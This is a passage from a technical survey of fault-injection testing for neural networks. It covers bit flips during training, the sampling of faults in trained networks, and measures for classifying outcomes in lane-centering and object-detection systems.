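The language-model studies differ on which part of a training step is most sensitive to errors. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of a single graphics processor and found the backward pass far more sensitive than the forward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in weight gradients did little harm, while errors in forward outputs and input gradients often crashed training. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because Tyagi and colleagues averaged weight gradients across 16 processors, which reduced an error on one processor to a sixteenth. A tester should therefore inject all three kinds of error, on as many devices as the real training uses.

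Altenbernd and colleagues also found a problem with gradient clipping, a common safeguard against oversized gradients. The program computes the norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared gradients. If the norm exceeds a limit, the program multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the norm. If a fault makes the norm infinite, this factor becomes zero, and the program discards the gradients from all devices for that step. The optimizer then continues with only its old averages.

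In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared short-lived and lasting damage. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps and counted a change in loss as damage only if it exceeded the largest difference between fault-free runs. In the forward pass, the faults with the most lasting effect were in the queries and keys, the values that the attention mechanism uses to determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others. These faults hardly changed the loss at first, whereas faults in most other places caused larger jumps that faded. Networks without attention have no queries or keys, so this finding does not apply to them.

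In the backward pass, the fault's location mattered less than the size of the gradients. Small numbers have more zeros in their exponent bits, and flipping a zero to one enlarges the number. In BF16, flipping the exponent bit worth 16 multiplies a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ by 65,536. Xia and colleagues multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor, and divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. The example gradient becomes 2⁻⁵, whose exponent has a one in that position, so the same flip shrinks it by a factor of 65,536. The highest exponent bit is still zero, so flipping it is still disastrous.

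| Mechanism | Networks tested | Application to convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer history keeps a faulty gradient | ResNet, NFNet and others by He | Observed directly |
| Moving variance keeps a faulty value | ResNet by He | Observed directly, but GPT-2 and LLaMA models have no moving variance |
| Infinite norm cancels an update | LLaMA models by Altenbernd and colleagues | Plausible wherever the program clips gradients in this way |
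| Bit flips enlarge small gradients | Language models by Xia and colleagues | Plausible, because it follows from the number format |
| Weights drift under a normal loss curve | Language models by Ma and colleagues and Tyagi and colleagues | Plausible, but these studies do not show how much accuracy a detector would lose |
| Faulty queries and keys cause lasting damage | Language models by Xia and colleagues | Relevant only if the network includes attention |

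The percentages in the language-model studies should not be applied to a lane detector. Its training is much shorter, so damage from a fault has less time to accumulate, but the network also has less time to recover.

### Defects in the training program

A programming mistake can do the same damage even when the hardware works correctly. Mutation testing imitates such mistakes by changing one thing in a program, then checks whether the tests detect the change. The changed program is called a mutant, and a test that detects it is said to "kill" it. The tool DeepCrime applies this method to neural networks.

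A mutant might use the wrong learning rate or loss function, stop training too early, leave out an activation function or fail to shuffle the images. Developers often add mirrored images to enlarge a dataset, so a plausible mutant for a lane detector mirrors the images but not their lane annotations. Half of the training examples could then have lane lines in the wrong place.

In conventional software, one different output can kill a mutant, but with neural networks the tester has to compare groups of repeated trainings, as with annotation faults. A sensible rule requires both a statistically significant difference and a minimum effect size, such as half the standard deviation between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and 20 trainings of each program, a drop of 0.008 in the average score would meet both conditions. With 200 trainings of each, a drop of 0.002 would also be statistically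 significant, but it is only a fifth of a standard deviation and is weak evidence of the quality of the tests.

A surviving mutant may be harmless, or the test images may be too easy to expose it. A test set of mostly straight roads, for example, may not reveal a mutant that performs badly on bends. An average score over all pixels can also hide a constant sideways offset of the lane lines.

### Records to keep from a training run

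If a problem appears months after training, engineers can trace it to the training run only if they kept the right records:

- **For repeating the run:** the version of the data, the order of the images, all random seeds, the versions of the program and its libraries, and a record of which device did which work.
- **For every step:** the loss, the gradient norm before clipping, the largest values in the optimizer history and moving variance, the size of the weight update, and any skipped update.
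- **At regular intervals:** a full checkpoint containing the weights, optimizer history and moving averages, together with the test accuracy at that point.

The size of the update can reveal a fault before the loss does. In experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, it jumped immediately after a fault in the backward pass, while the loss rose gradually over the following steps. Their detector, which combines the update size with the gradient norm, added about 1% to the training time. Repeating each suspicious step brought the final loss back to the fault-free level in models of three sizes. However, they switched off the injected fault during the repetition. With a permanent defect, the program would have to repeat the step on another device.

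Full checkpoints take little space for small networks. Adam stores two extra numbers per weight, so a checkpoint of Tiny YOLO's 8.8 million weights takes about 106 megabytes in 32-bit format, and a hundred take about 11 gigabytes. Checkpoints also reduce the computation needed for injection experiments. Xia and colleagues started all runs in their final comparison from the same checkpoint at step 1,221 of 2,035, which saved them from repeating the first 60% of training each time.

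Engineers can check old training runs for silent errors if they have checkpoints and the order of operations was fixed. They load a checkpoint on another machine, repeat the training up to the next checkpoint, and compare the two results bit by bit. If fault-free machines of this type always produce identical results, any difference indicates a fault in that stretch. If a defective device corrupts 1% of its steps at random, a stretch of 500 steps has a 99% chance of containing at least one error, so a few spot checks would probably expose the device. A single particle strike affects only one stretch, so checking 5% of the stretches would have only a 5% chance of finding it.

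## Deciding how many faults to inject into a trained network, and which

Testing a fault in a trained network requires no retraining, but there are usually far too many possible faults to test them all. YOLOP, which detects the lane lines in the simulated lane centering system, has 7,940,846 weights of 32 bits each, so about 254 million bits could flip. Simulating one 23-second drive for each flip at real-time speed would take 185 years. A flip can also occur during any of the drive's 460 frames, so testing every flip in every frame of nine scenes would take more than a trillion experiments.

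Exhaustive tests are possible only for small networks. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues tested every stuck-at fault in the 268,346 weights of ResNet-20, an image classifier. Running 10,000 images for each of the 17 million faults took 37 days on a computer with one graphics processor. MobileNetV2, with 2.2 million weights, took 54 days.

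Hegde and colleagues reduced the work on YOLOP by flipping only the most significant bit of each weight and using a few selected frames per scene. This stage still took about 735 processor core-hours per scene. Taken literally, the most significant bit is the sign bit, which is less dangerous to flip than the highest exponent bit, so a reader would need to check the bit number before treating such a campaign as a worst case.

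Flipping two bits at once multiplies the number of possible faults again. A 32-bit weight contains 496 pairs of bits. Supercombo, OpenPilot's network, has 5.8 million weights, so it has 186 million bits and 2.9 billion pairs in which both bits are in the same weight. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, lists 5.8 billion because it counts each pair in both orders. If the two flips can be anywhere in the network, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ pairs.

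### The sample size for an average

Testers usually draw a random sample of faults and use it to estimate what share of all possible faults is critical. They first have to define "critical", for example as shifting the computed lane centre by more than 20 centimetres.

Suppose a share *p* of all *N* possible faults is critical and the tester injects *n* of them, chosen at random without repeats. The share of critical faults in the sample then varies from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of

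√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) × √((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1))

The second square root corrects for the finite number of faults. It is close to 1 for a small sample and falls to 0 when *n* equals *N*, because a complete test has no sampling error. The margin of error *e* is *t* standard deviations, where *t* depends on the desired confidence. Setting *e* equal to *t* times the expression above and solving for *n* gives

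*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) / (*t*² × *p*(1 − *p*)))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for single flips in YOLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of possible faults | 254,107,072 |
| *p* | Assumed share of critical faults | 0.5 |
| *e* | Margin of error | 0.01, or one percentage point |
| *t* | Number of standard deviations | 2.58 for 99% confidence (1.96 for 95%) |
| *n* | Number of injections | 16,640 |

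The tester doesn't know *p* in advance, so the safe choice is to assume 0.5, which makes *p*(1 − *p*), and therefore the sample, as large as possible. A 99% confidence level means that if the tester repeated the campaign many times with new random samples, the estimate would be within one percentage point of the true share in at least about 99% of those campaigns.

The size of the network hardly affects how many faults need to be injected. ResNet-20 has a fifteenth as many possible faults as YOLOP, but it needs 16,625 injections, compared with 16,640 for YOLOP. Halving the margin of error requires about four times as many injections.

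The formula applies only to random samples. For their driving simulations, Hegde and colleagues chose the 1,000 most harmful flips in each scene and quoted a 1% margin of error at 95% confidence, while acknowledging that the sample was not random. Even a random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of about 3% with *p* at 0.5. A deliberately chosen sample has no such margin, because its result applies only to the chosen flips and can't be used to estimate the effect of the average flip.

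Running more images doesn't make up for injecting too few faults. A campaign with 16,640 faults and 10,000 images produces 166 million outputs, but the 10,000 outputs for each fault are related. If the sample happens to include unusually harmful faults, they can distort the result on every image.

### Rare dangerous faults

A margin of one percentage point is of little use if only one fault in ten thousand is dangerous. Suppose none of the 16,640 injections into YOLOP is critical. If the true share is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which is approximately

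3 / *n* = 3 / 16,640 = 0.018%

This small percentage still allows for about 45,800 critical fault sites among the 254 million. If only 1,000 sites were critical, a sample of this size would have a 94% chance of missing them all.

When only a few injected faults prove critical, the margin of error from the formula also becomes misleading, because the formula assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the true value. For three critical faults in 16,640 injections, it would give a 95% interval with a lower limit below zero. An exact calculation gives an interval of about 0.004% to 0.053%, with the upper limit about 14 times the lower. To measure a true share of 0.01% to within a tenth of its value at 99% confidence, the tester would need about 6.5 million injections.

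A single sample for the whole network is also poorly suited to comparing its parts. Only 27 of the 16,625 injections into ResNet-20 fall in the first layer, so the margin of error for that layer is about 25 percentage points at 99% confidence and *p* = 0.5. Ruospo and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption that every injection has the same chance of being critical, which is false when layers and bits differ. The assumption is harmless when estimating the network's overall average, because every random draw from the full list has the same chance of hitting a critical fault, but it becomes a problem when a tester uses the same sample to rank layers or bits.

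### Sampling each bit of each layer

Stratified sampling divides the faults into groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each. Faults within a stratum should behave similarly. Ruospo and colleagues make one stratum for each bit position in each layer, assuming that flipping a given bit has about the same chance of doing harm in any weight of the same layer.

Applying the formula with *p* = 0.5 to every stratum of ResNet-20 requires 4.9 million injections, or 28% of all possible faults. The first layer, for example, has 432 weights and therefore 864 stuck-at faults per bit position, and the formula requires injecting 821 of them.

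To reduce the number of faults to inject, Ruospo and colleagues estimate *p* for each bit position from the weights alone. They average how far a flip in that position would move each weight. The position with the smallest average change gets a *p* of 0. The one with the largest gets 0.5, as do positions with extreme averages, such as the highest exponent bit. Bits that barely change a weight therefore receive few injections.

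They compared four ways of sampling with the exhaustive results, each planned for a 1% margin at 99% confidence:

| Sampling method | Injections, ResNet-20 | Average margin per layer | Injections, MobileNetV2 | Average margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample for the whole network | 16,625 | 1.57% | 16,639 | 3.28% |
| One sample per layer | 307,650 | 0.19% | 838,988 | 0.01% |
| One sample per bit and layer, *p* = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 0.06% | 14,894,400 | 0.001% |
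| One sample per bit and layer, *p* from the weights | 207,837 | 0.08% | 778,951 | 0.008% |

The method in the last row injected 1.21% of the possible faults in ResNet-20 and 0.55% in MobileNetV2, and its results were within 1% of those from exhaustive injection. It needed about a third fewer injections than sampling each layer for ResNet-20, but only 7% fewer for MobileNetV2. Its main advantage is that it also shows which bits are dangerous.

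The saving depends on the assumption that larger changes do more harm. As *p* approaches 0, so does the number of injections, which leaves testers little chance of discovering that the assumption is wrong. A tester can guard against this by injecting at least a few hundred faults into every stratum, whatever the formula gives. Both networks in the comparison were small classifiers of tiny photographs, so it doesn't show that the method works as well for a lane detector.

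### Sampling by value with TreeFI

Flips of the same bit in the same layer can still have very different effects, because flipping bit 30 enlarges small values but shrinks values of 2 or more. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore further divides each combination of layer and bit into intervals of values.

TreeFI first records how often each value occurs in a layer. It reads weights directly from the network and collects activations by running the network on a set of images. It then uses a regression tree, a simple model that splits a range where a quantity changes most, to divide the values into intervals within which a bit flip causes a similar numerical change. This produces at most about 15 intervals per layer and bit and requires no fault injection.

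Each interval *k* gets a risk score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1. In the main setting for activations, the score is 0.5 if the typical change is ten times the largest fault-free value in the layer. It approaches 1 for larger changes and 0 for smaller ones. If *W*ₖ is the share of values in the interval, the number of injections is proportional to

*W*ₖ × √(*r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ))

Common intervals therefore receive more injections, as do those with a score near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict. After the campaign, TreeFI multiplies each interval's measured failure rate by *W*ₖ and adds up the results. Suppose 90% of a layer's activations are below 2, and flipping bit 30 changes the network's answer in 30% of tests on those activations and 2% of tests on the rest. The estimate for that layer and bit is then 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%.

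Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI with the method that samples each bit of each layer using an estimated *p*, again for a 1% margin at 99% confidence:

| Network and fault location | Injections, earlier method | Injections, TreeFI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, activations | 740,354 | 34,934 | 21.2 times |
| RepVGG-A0, activations | 1,812,919 | 103,552 | 17.5 times |
| DeiT-Small, activations | 1,749,489 | 24,254 | 72.1 times |
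| ResNet8, weights | 753,050 | 79,426 | 9.5 times |
| RepVGG-A0, weights in 10 layers | 1,108,540 | 62,063 | 17.9 times |
| DeiT-Tiny, weights in 6 layers | 310,446 | 48,465 | 6.4 times |

The largest reduction, 72.1 times, is for activations in DeiT-Small, a transformer (a type of network built around attention). The reductions for the two convolutional networks are smaller, from 9.5 to 21.2 times, but the campaign on ResNet8 activations still took 28 minutes instead of more than seven hours.

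An exhaustive check exists only for activations in ResNet8, where TreeFI stayed within the 1% target and was on average closer to the true rates than the earlier method. For the other networks, Bires and colleagues could show only that the sampling methods agreed with one another. They also tried 88 combinations of the two settings that control the risk score. On ResNet8, 28 combinations missed the target, mostly those that made the score jump from 0 to 1.

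The risk score is a guess from the size of the numerical change, so a poor guess can leave an important interval with too few injections. The tester can check this afterwards. If *n*ₖ is the number of injections in an interval and *p*ₖ the measured failure rate, the margin actually achieved is approximately

*t* × √(sum of *W*ₖ² × *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / *n*ₖ)

If this is larger than planned, the intervals that contribute most to the sum need more injections. TreeFI's published results cover only single-bit flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers, so anyone using it on a network with 8-bit weights would have to validate it again.

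### Searching for dangerous faults

An engineer who wants to know whether any fault can make the car steer into the next lane needs to find dangerous faults more than to estimate the average effect of a fault. A guided search looks for them using information about the network.

BinFI, a tool from 2019, uses binary search to find the critical bits in each value. It assumes that a larger change in the same direction does at least as much harm as a smaller one. If flipping a middle bit is critical, BinFI counts all flips that cause a larger change as critical too and continues among the smaller ones. If the middle flip is harmless, it continues among the larger ones. Each test halves the remaining bits, so a few tests per value can replace 32. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) cites BinFI's published results, in which the tool found 99% of the critical faults with about a fifth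 of the injections of a full campaign. For YOLOP, which has 254 million possible flips, a fifth would still be about 51 million injections.

Importance sampling draws faults at random but favours those that seem likely to matter. ISimDL calculates from gradients how strongly each weight or activation affects the network's computation, and how strongly each bit affects the stored number. It is more likely to select sites where these effects are larger. In tests on two image classifiers, up to 59.4% of the injected faults were critical, meaning they lowered accuracy by more than a set amount, and the search reached this rate in fewer than 100 injections. The rate was up to 15 times that of uniform random sampling. On one of the classifiers, VGG-11, weighting each bit by its place value worked better than using the gradients, and some variants of the search did worse than uniform sampling.

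Bayesian methods use a probabilistic model to predict which faults are worth simulating. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies this approach to the outputs of a self-driving system's modules, such as the throttle command, to find situations where a fault would reduce a positive safety margin to zero or less. The search found 561 critical faults, while none of the random single injections led to a hazard. An exhaustive search would have taken 272 days.

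Taylor-based ranking gives every weight *w* an importance score of

(*g* × *w*)²

where *g* is the gradient of the network's error for that weight. The product *g* × *w* is a first-order Taylor estimate of how much the error would change if the weight became zero, and squaring it removes the sign. Developers originally used the score to find weights they could delete. Schmedding and colleagues used it to choose targets for double flips in OpenPilot. Random flips led to a hazard, such as leaving the lane or following too closely, in 2.6% of simulated drives. The figure rose to 10.8% for the 500 highest-ranked weights and 22.7% for the top 50.

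Zhao and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same ranking, but their comparison runs flipped only sign bits, which probably explains part of the difference. Their search also starts with the ranking. It takes the top 100 weights, tries flips in the upper 16 bits of each, and keeps the flip that moves the predicted path furthest in the chosen direction. It then repeats the search with that flip in place, and the two rounds require about 3,200 trials on recorded driving images. Even when the flips occurred at random moments, the car left its lane in 68% of simulated drives, compared with 1% without faults.

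The ranking can also miss dangerous faults, because a first-order estimate is valid only for small changes. A search limited to the top 100 weights may skip a weight of 0.001 because its score is very low, even though flipping its highest exponent bit would change it to about 3 × 10³⁵.

A guided search has a price: its hit rate is not a probability of failure. Suppose a search directs half of its injections at 1% of the fault sites, where 60% of faults are critical, and spreads the other half over the remaining sites, where 0.2% are critical. About 30% of its injections will be critical. If all sites are equally likely to suffer a fault, the correct share is

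0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.8%

With importance sampling, the tester can make this correction by dividing each result by how many times more often the search selected that site than uniform sampling would have. This requires every site to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Colucci and colleagues report the uncorrected hit rate because they want to find critical faults quickly. Results from a fixed list, such as the top 50 weights, cannot be corrected because the other sites had no chance of selection. BinFI is a partial exception because it assigns an outcome to every bit it considers, so its total count can approximate the true share if its assumption about larger changes holds.

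A tester who wants both to estimate the share of critical faults and to collect dangerous examples should run two campaigns and keep their results separate. The first should use random or stratified sampling, and the second a guided search. If the guided search finds no dangerous faults, the report should state which sites it could have selected and how many it tried.

### Choosing the test images

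The number of images can affect computing time as much as the number of faults. At one millisecond per image, running 10,000 images for each of 16,640 faults takes almost two days. In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small set of difficult images could reveal the same critical faults as the full set. They counted a fault as critical if it changed the classification of at least one image.

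They measured difficulty with EL2N, the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The score is close to 0 if the network is confident and right, and about 1.41 if it is confident and wrong. If the correct label and one other each get 50% probability, the score is about 0.71. An image with a score in the middle of the range is therefore often close to the boundary between two labels, where a small disturbance can change the answer.

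For the classifier ResNet18, 211 images from the middle of the range (2.11% of the test set) revealed 822 of the 826 critical faults. The same number of random images revealed 496 on average. With MobileNetV2, however, 14% of the images revealed only 1,122 of 1,614 critical faults, so before relying on a small image set, the tester should compare its results with those of the full test set for some of the faults.

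Difficult images save time when testing whether a fault can ever do harm. Bellarmino and colleagues found that they overestimate how often a fault changes the output on an ordinary image, so they give only an upper bound on that rate, while random images give an unbiased estimate. The share of faults that ever change an output can be considerably higher than that rate. With ResNet18, 5.0% of the faults changed at least one of the 10,000 classifications, but the classification changed in only 2.5% of all fault-image combinations.

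The number of test images also affects how many faults are found to be critical. In tests of the same list of faults, about 500 were critical on 211 random images and 826 on 10,000. A statement that 5% of faults are critical is therefore incomplete without the number of images and the limit that defines harm.

EL2N requires a correct label for each image and a set of probabilities, which the lane centre calculation doesn't provide. For a lane detector, the tester could instead select frames in which many pixels score close to the threshold for counting as a lane line, along with frames that show bends, worn markings or vehicles cutting in. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 460 frames from one drive vary much less than 460 frames from different roads. To estimate an average over normal driving, the tester should select drives at random and then take a few frames from each.

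## Classifying the outcomes and turning them into failure rates

A campaign produces thousands of network outputs, which the tester compares with the golden run. Before counting outcomes, the tester has to define the outcome classes and the limit at which a wrong output counts as harmful. These definitions can greatly change the percentages obtained from the same injections, and those percentages later determine the failure rate.

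### Four outcome classes

| Outcome | What the tester observes | What it means for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The measured output matches the golden run | Nothing changes |
| Silent data corruption (SDC) | The output differs, and no error signal appears | The car acts on a wrong output |
| Detected error | A check reports the fault | The car can correct the error, warn the driver or switch the function off |
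| Crash or hang | The output never arrives or arrives too late | The function stops until the software restarts |

To classify a run, the tester first checks whether an output arrived within a fixed time limit. If it did, the tester checks for an error report and then compares the output with the golden run.

An outcome counts as "detected" only if the car has a check that catches it. If a bit flip produces a NaN and no software in the car checks for NaNs, the outcome is silent data corruption, even though the tester can see the NaN in the log. A detected error can still do harm, because the car may lose lane centering in the middle of a bend.

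The percentages also depend on the denominator. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) count only faults that reach data the program uses. Other researchers divide by all injected faults, including stuck-at faults that set a bit to the value it already has, and so get a lower percentage.

### How the definition of corruption changes the count

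An image classifier gives each label a confidence score and ranks the labels by it. A tiny change in one score rarely matters, so Li and colleagues do not compare outputs bit by bit. They use four definitions of silent data corruption:

- **SDC-1:** the top label differs from the golden run's.
- **SDC-5:** the top label is not among the golden run's top five.
- **SDC-10%:** the top label's confidence differs by more than 10% from the fault-free value.
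- **SDC-20%:** the same, with a limit of 20%.

The "unsafe" class of Ruospo and colleagues, described earlier, is stricter for classifiers because it includes any fault that changes the label or shifts the confidence by more than 5%.

Suppose the golden run labels an image "truck" with a confidence of 0.60, followed by bus, van, car and trailer. Five invented faults then count as follows:

| Top label with the fault | SDC-1 | SDC-5 | SDC-10% | SDC-20% | Unsafe (5% limit) |
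|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, 0.56 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Truck, 0.52 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Truck, 0.46 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bus, 0.45 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bird, 0.90 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **2** | **1** | **4** | **3** | **5** |

The same five faults give a corruption rate of anywhere between 20% and 100%.

In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the choice of definition mattered more when a network had few labels. AlexNet and CaffeNet choose among 1,000 labels, and all four definitions gave nearly the same result, because when a fault changed the top label, the new one was usually outside the original top five and the confidence changed by more than 20%. The five-layer ConvNet has only ten labels, so a wrong label was often still in the original top five. SDC-5 was therefore rare, while shifts in confidence were common.

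SDC-5 is a poor measure for driving. A traffic-light classifier would probably rank red and green in its top five for every image, so SDC-5 would not count a fault that swapped them. SDC-1 better reflects what the car acts on, but it treats every change of class as equally serious.

A bit-by-bit comparison counts far more faults than any of these definitions. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, between 1.6% and 19.4% of faults, depending on the layer, changed some bit at the end of the last layer, but only about 5.5% of those changed the ranking.

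Studies can use the same label for different sets of outcomes. Ruospo and colleagues label their graphs of unsafe faults "SDC-1", but their unsafe class also includes confidence shifts and, for object detection, shifted bounding boxes. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the SDC-1 results of Li and colleagues.

### Measures for object detection

A detector can output several boxes per image instead of one top answer. The tester can pair each box from the faulty run with a box of the same class from the golden (fault-free) run, for example if their intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. The tester then counts unmatched golden boxes as lost objects and unmatched boxes from the faulty run as invented ones.

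Researchers at Intel proposed an image-level measure called IVMOD, the image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection. It is based on the share of images in which a fault makes the network lose or invent objects. Average precision, the usual accuracy score, can hide such changes. Suppose an image shows 40 pedestrians, 39 on the pavement and one stepping onto the road, and the golden run finds them all:

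| Run | Lost | Invented | Average precision for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden run | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Fault removes the pedestrian on the road | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |
| Fault adds 20 boxes with lower confidence than all real ones | 0 | 20 | 1.000 |

Losing the pedestrian on the road lowers the score by only 0.025. In a test set with 4,000 pedestrians, the same loss would lower it by at most 0.00025. The 20 false pedestrian detections don't affect the score, because they come after the last correct detection in the ranking, where recall has already reached its maximum. The car might still brake for them if their confidence is high enough. An image-level measure would count both faulty runs as corrupted.

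Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, measures detection consistency, the share of golden detections that have a match in the faulty run. An output that scores below 0.90 counts as unusable. The image with the lost pedestrian scores 39/40, or 0.975, and passes. Objects that appear only in the faulty run do not affect the score. Munir also records the difference in the number of objects, but does not use it to decide whether an output is usable.

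For driving, the tester should report lost and invented objects per image, separately for each class, and should also count pedestrians in or near the car's path separately. The difference in the number of objects is not enough, because one lost pedestrian and one invented one cancel out.

### Measures for segmentation and lane centering

Segmentation assigns each pixel to a category, such as lane line or drivable area. The tester can again compute IoU, by dividing the number of pixels that the golden and faulty masks share by the number in either mask. Munir calls a mask unusable if its mean IoU is below 0.90 or its area changes by more than 10%. Another limit is a Pearson correlation of 0.85 between the two masks; identical masks have a correlation of 1.

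These limits are much stricter for narrow shapes. If a lane line 10 pixels wide becomes one pixel wider on each side, its IoU with the golden mask falls to 10/12, or 0.83, and its area grows by 20%. The line fails both limits, but its middle has not moved, so the computed lane centre may not change. If a drivable area 600 pixels wide grows by the same amount, its IoU is still 0.997.

Averaging over a drive can also hide serious errors. Suppose a fault makes the lane lines disappear in 30 of 400 frames and leaves the others perfect. The mean IoU is 0.925 and the mean area difference is 7.5%, so the drive stays within both limits. If those 30 frames are consecutive, the system has no lane lines for a second and a half at 20 frames a second. The tester should also report the worst frame and the longest run of bad frames.

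Lane centering acts on the sideways offset of the lane centre in metres, so the most direct measure of a fault's effect is the difference between the faulty and golden offsets. With the values assumed earlier (a point 10 metres ahead and a steering ratio of 15), an error of 20 centimetres changes the steering wheel angle by about 17 degrees. A tester can use this conversion to choose a limit, then record the largest error and how long it stays above the limit. Frames in which the software finds no lane centre need a separate class, because they have no offset to average.

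### Results by bit and number format

Li and colleagues injected 3,000 random bit flips for each latch (the circuit that stores one value between calculations) in their simulated accelerator, with one flip per run. They left out faults in control logic. Exponent bits were the most dangerous bits in floating-point numbers, both in this campaign and in the stuck-at tests by Ruospo and colleagues.

Fixed-point numbers have no exponent, and only flips in their whole-number bits caused failures. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats in CaffeNet. In the format with 21 whole-number bits, flipping bit 30 changes a value by about a million, and 26.65% of these flips changed the top label. In the format with five whole-number bits, flipping the same bit changes a value by 16, and 0.22% of these flips changed the top label. Activations in CaffeNet's first layer normally lie between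 about −870 and 610, so a change of 16 is often small by comparison.

The size of the error predicts the outcome better than which bit is faulty. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, 80% of the wrong values that changed the top label lay outside the normal range of their layer, compared with 9.67% of the wrong values that did no harm.

The study also estimated how often bit flips in the arithmetic units would change the top label, in FIT:

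| Number format | ConvNet | AlexNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 21 bits for the whole part | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 5 bits for the whole part | 1.73 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit fixed point, 5 bits for the whole part | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The choice of format changes AlexNet's failure rate by a factor of about 200 but ConvNet's by only three. Even small errors can reorder ConvNet's ten labels, so avoiding enormous values helps it less. ConvNet's rate roughly halves between the last two formats, probably because a 16-bit unit has about half as many bits that can flip. A format can therefore be safer because each flip does less harm, because fewer bits can flip, or both.

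Munir's results cast some doubt on the rule that only the highest bits matter. Instead of flipping bits, the thesis mainly adds random noise to weights, scaled to the normal spread of the weights in the layer. This rarely produces enormous values, yet on average 2.9% of the "single-point" tests pushed the IoU of the lane lines below 0.90. The thin-line effect may explain part of this. Each test also repeats the injection ten times, so it may introduce more than one small error. Before skipping the mantissa bits in a lane detector, a tester should check whether faults in a sample of them change the offset in metres.

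### Results by layer and type of network

The campaigns produced different results about which layers are most sensitive. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, often come at the end of a classifier. Max-pooling layers shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring activations.

| Campaign | Injected fault | Network | Most sensitive layers |
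|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Bit flip during a calculation | AlexNet, CaffeNet | Fully connected layers; the first two layers were the least sensitive |
| Li and colleagues | Bit flip during a calculation | NiN | Little difference between its 12 layers |
| Beyer and colleagues | Bit flip in a layer's output | VGG16, VGG19 | First max-pooling layers |
| Beyer and colleagues | Bit flip in a layer's output | Small traffic-sign classifier | Last layer |
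| Ruospo and colleagues | Stuck-at fault in a weight | LeNet | Convolutional layers |
| Ruospo and colleagues | Stuck-at fault in a weight | Tiny YOLO | First layer; the others were similar |
| Munir | Noise in weights | YOLOP | Layers 40 and 42, and some of the earliest layers when the noise covered more weights |

Part of the disagreement comes from the fault location. A weight in a convolutional layer affects a whole feature map, while a weight in a fully connected layer contributes to a single output. This fits the result for LeNet, where the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in convolutional layers. Ruospo and colleagues note that this is the opposite of the trend for soft errors and suggest that a fault in an early layer damages the whole feature extraction process. A wrong activation, however, spreads further in a fully connected layer, which passes it to every output.

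Some networks also contain layers that reduce large errors. AlexNet and CaffeNet normalize each activation against its neighbours after each of their first two layers, which shrinks very large values. Li and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity of those two layers to this normalization. VGG16 and VGG19 have no such normalization, and Beyer and colleagues found that their early layers tended to be more sensitive than later ones.

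Li and colleagues found that max-pooling masks many faults, whereas Beyer and colleagues rank the first pooling layers as the most critical. These results also seem to conflict, but Beyer and colleagues used InjectTF2, which injects faults into a layer's output. By then, pooling has already discarded the smaller values and can no longer mask the fault, and each remaining activation represents a larger part of the image.

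Beyer and colleagues ran 100 injection experiments per layer and used 5,000 images for the VGG networks. To rank layers, Ruospo and colleagues injected about 9,000 faults into most layers but used only 37 digit images for LeNet and seven photographs for Tiny YOLO. In the photograph of horses mentioned earlier, unsafe outcomes from faults in the first layer were 10% more common, so a different choice of photographs could change that layer's lead.

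Munir's ranking of individual layers is much less certain. The campaign ran 385 random tests per fault pattern and driving video, spread over 102 sets of weights, so each set received only three or four. The thesis gives one set in layer 40 a failure probability of 1.0 because all three of its tests failed, but the exact 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 29% to 100%. The noise level also varied at random, so one set of weights may have received stronger noise than another.

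The comparison of YOLOP's three tasks uses more data. In the city video, noise in the pattern Munir calls "bullet wake" lowered the IoU of the lane lines below the limit in 73 of 385 tests. The drivable area failed the same check in 17 tests, and detection consistency was too low in 22. Lane detection was also the most affected task on average across all patterns and videos. Because the IoU limit is so strict for thin lines, these results don't prove that YOLOP's lane detection is less robust in a way that matters for steering.

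The average drop in confidence, which never exceeded the limit of 0.15, also makes the detector look better than it is. Munir calculates it only for objects found in both runs, so it leaves out objects that disappear.

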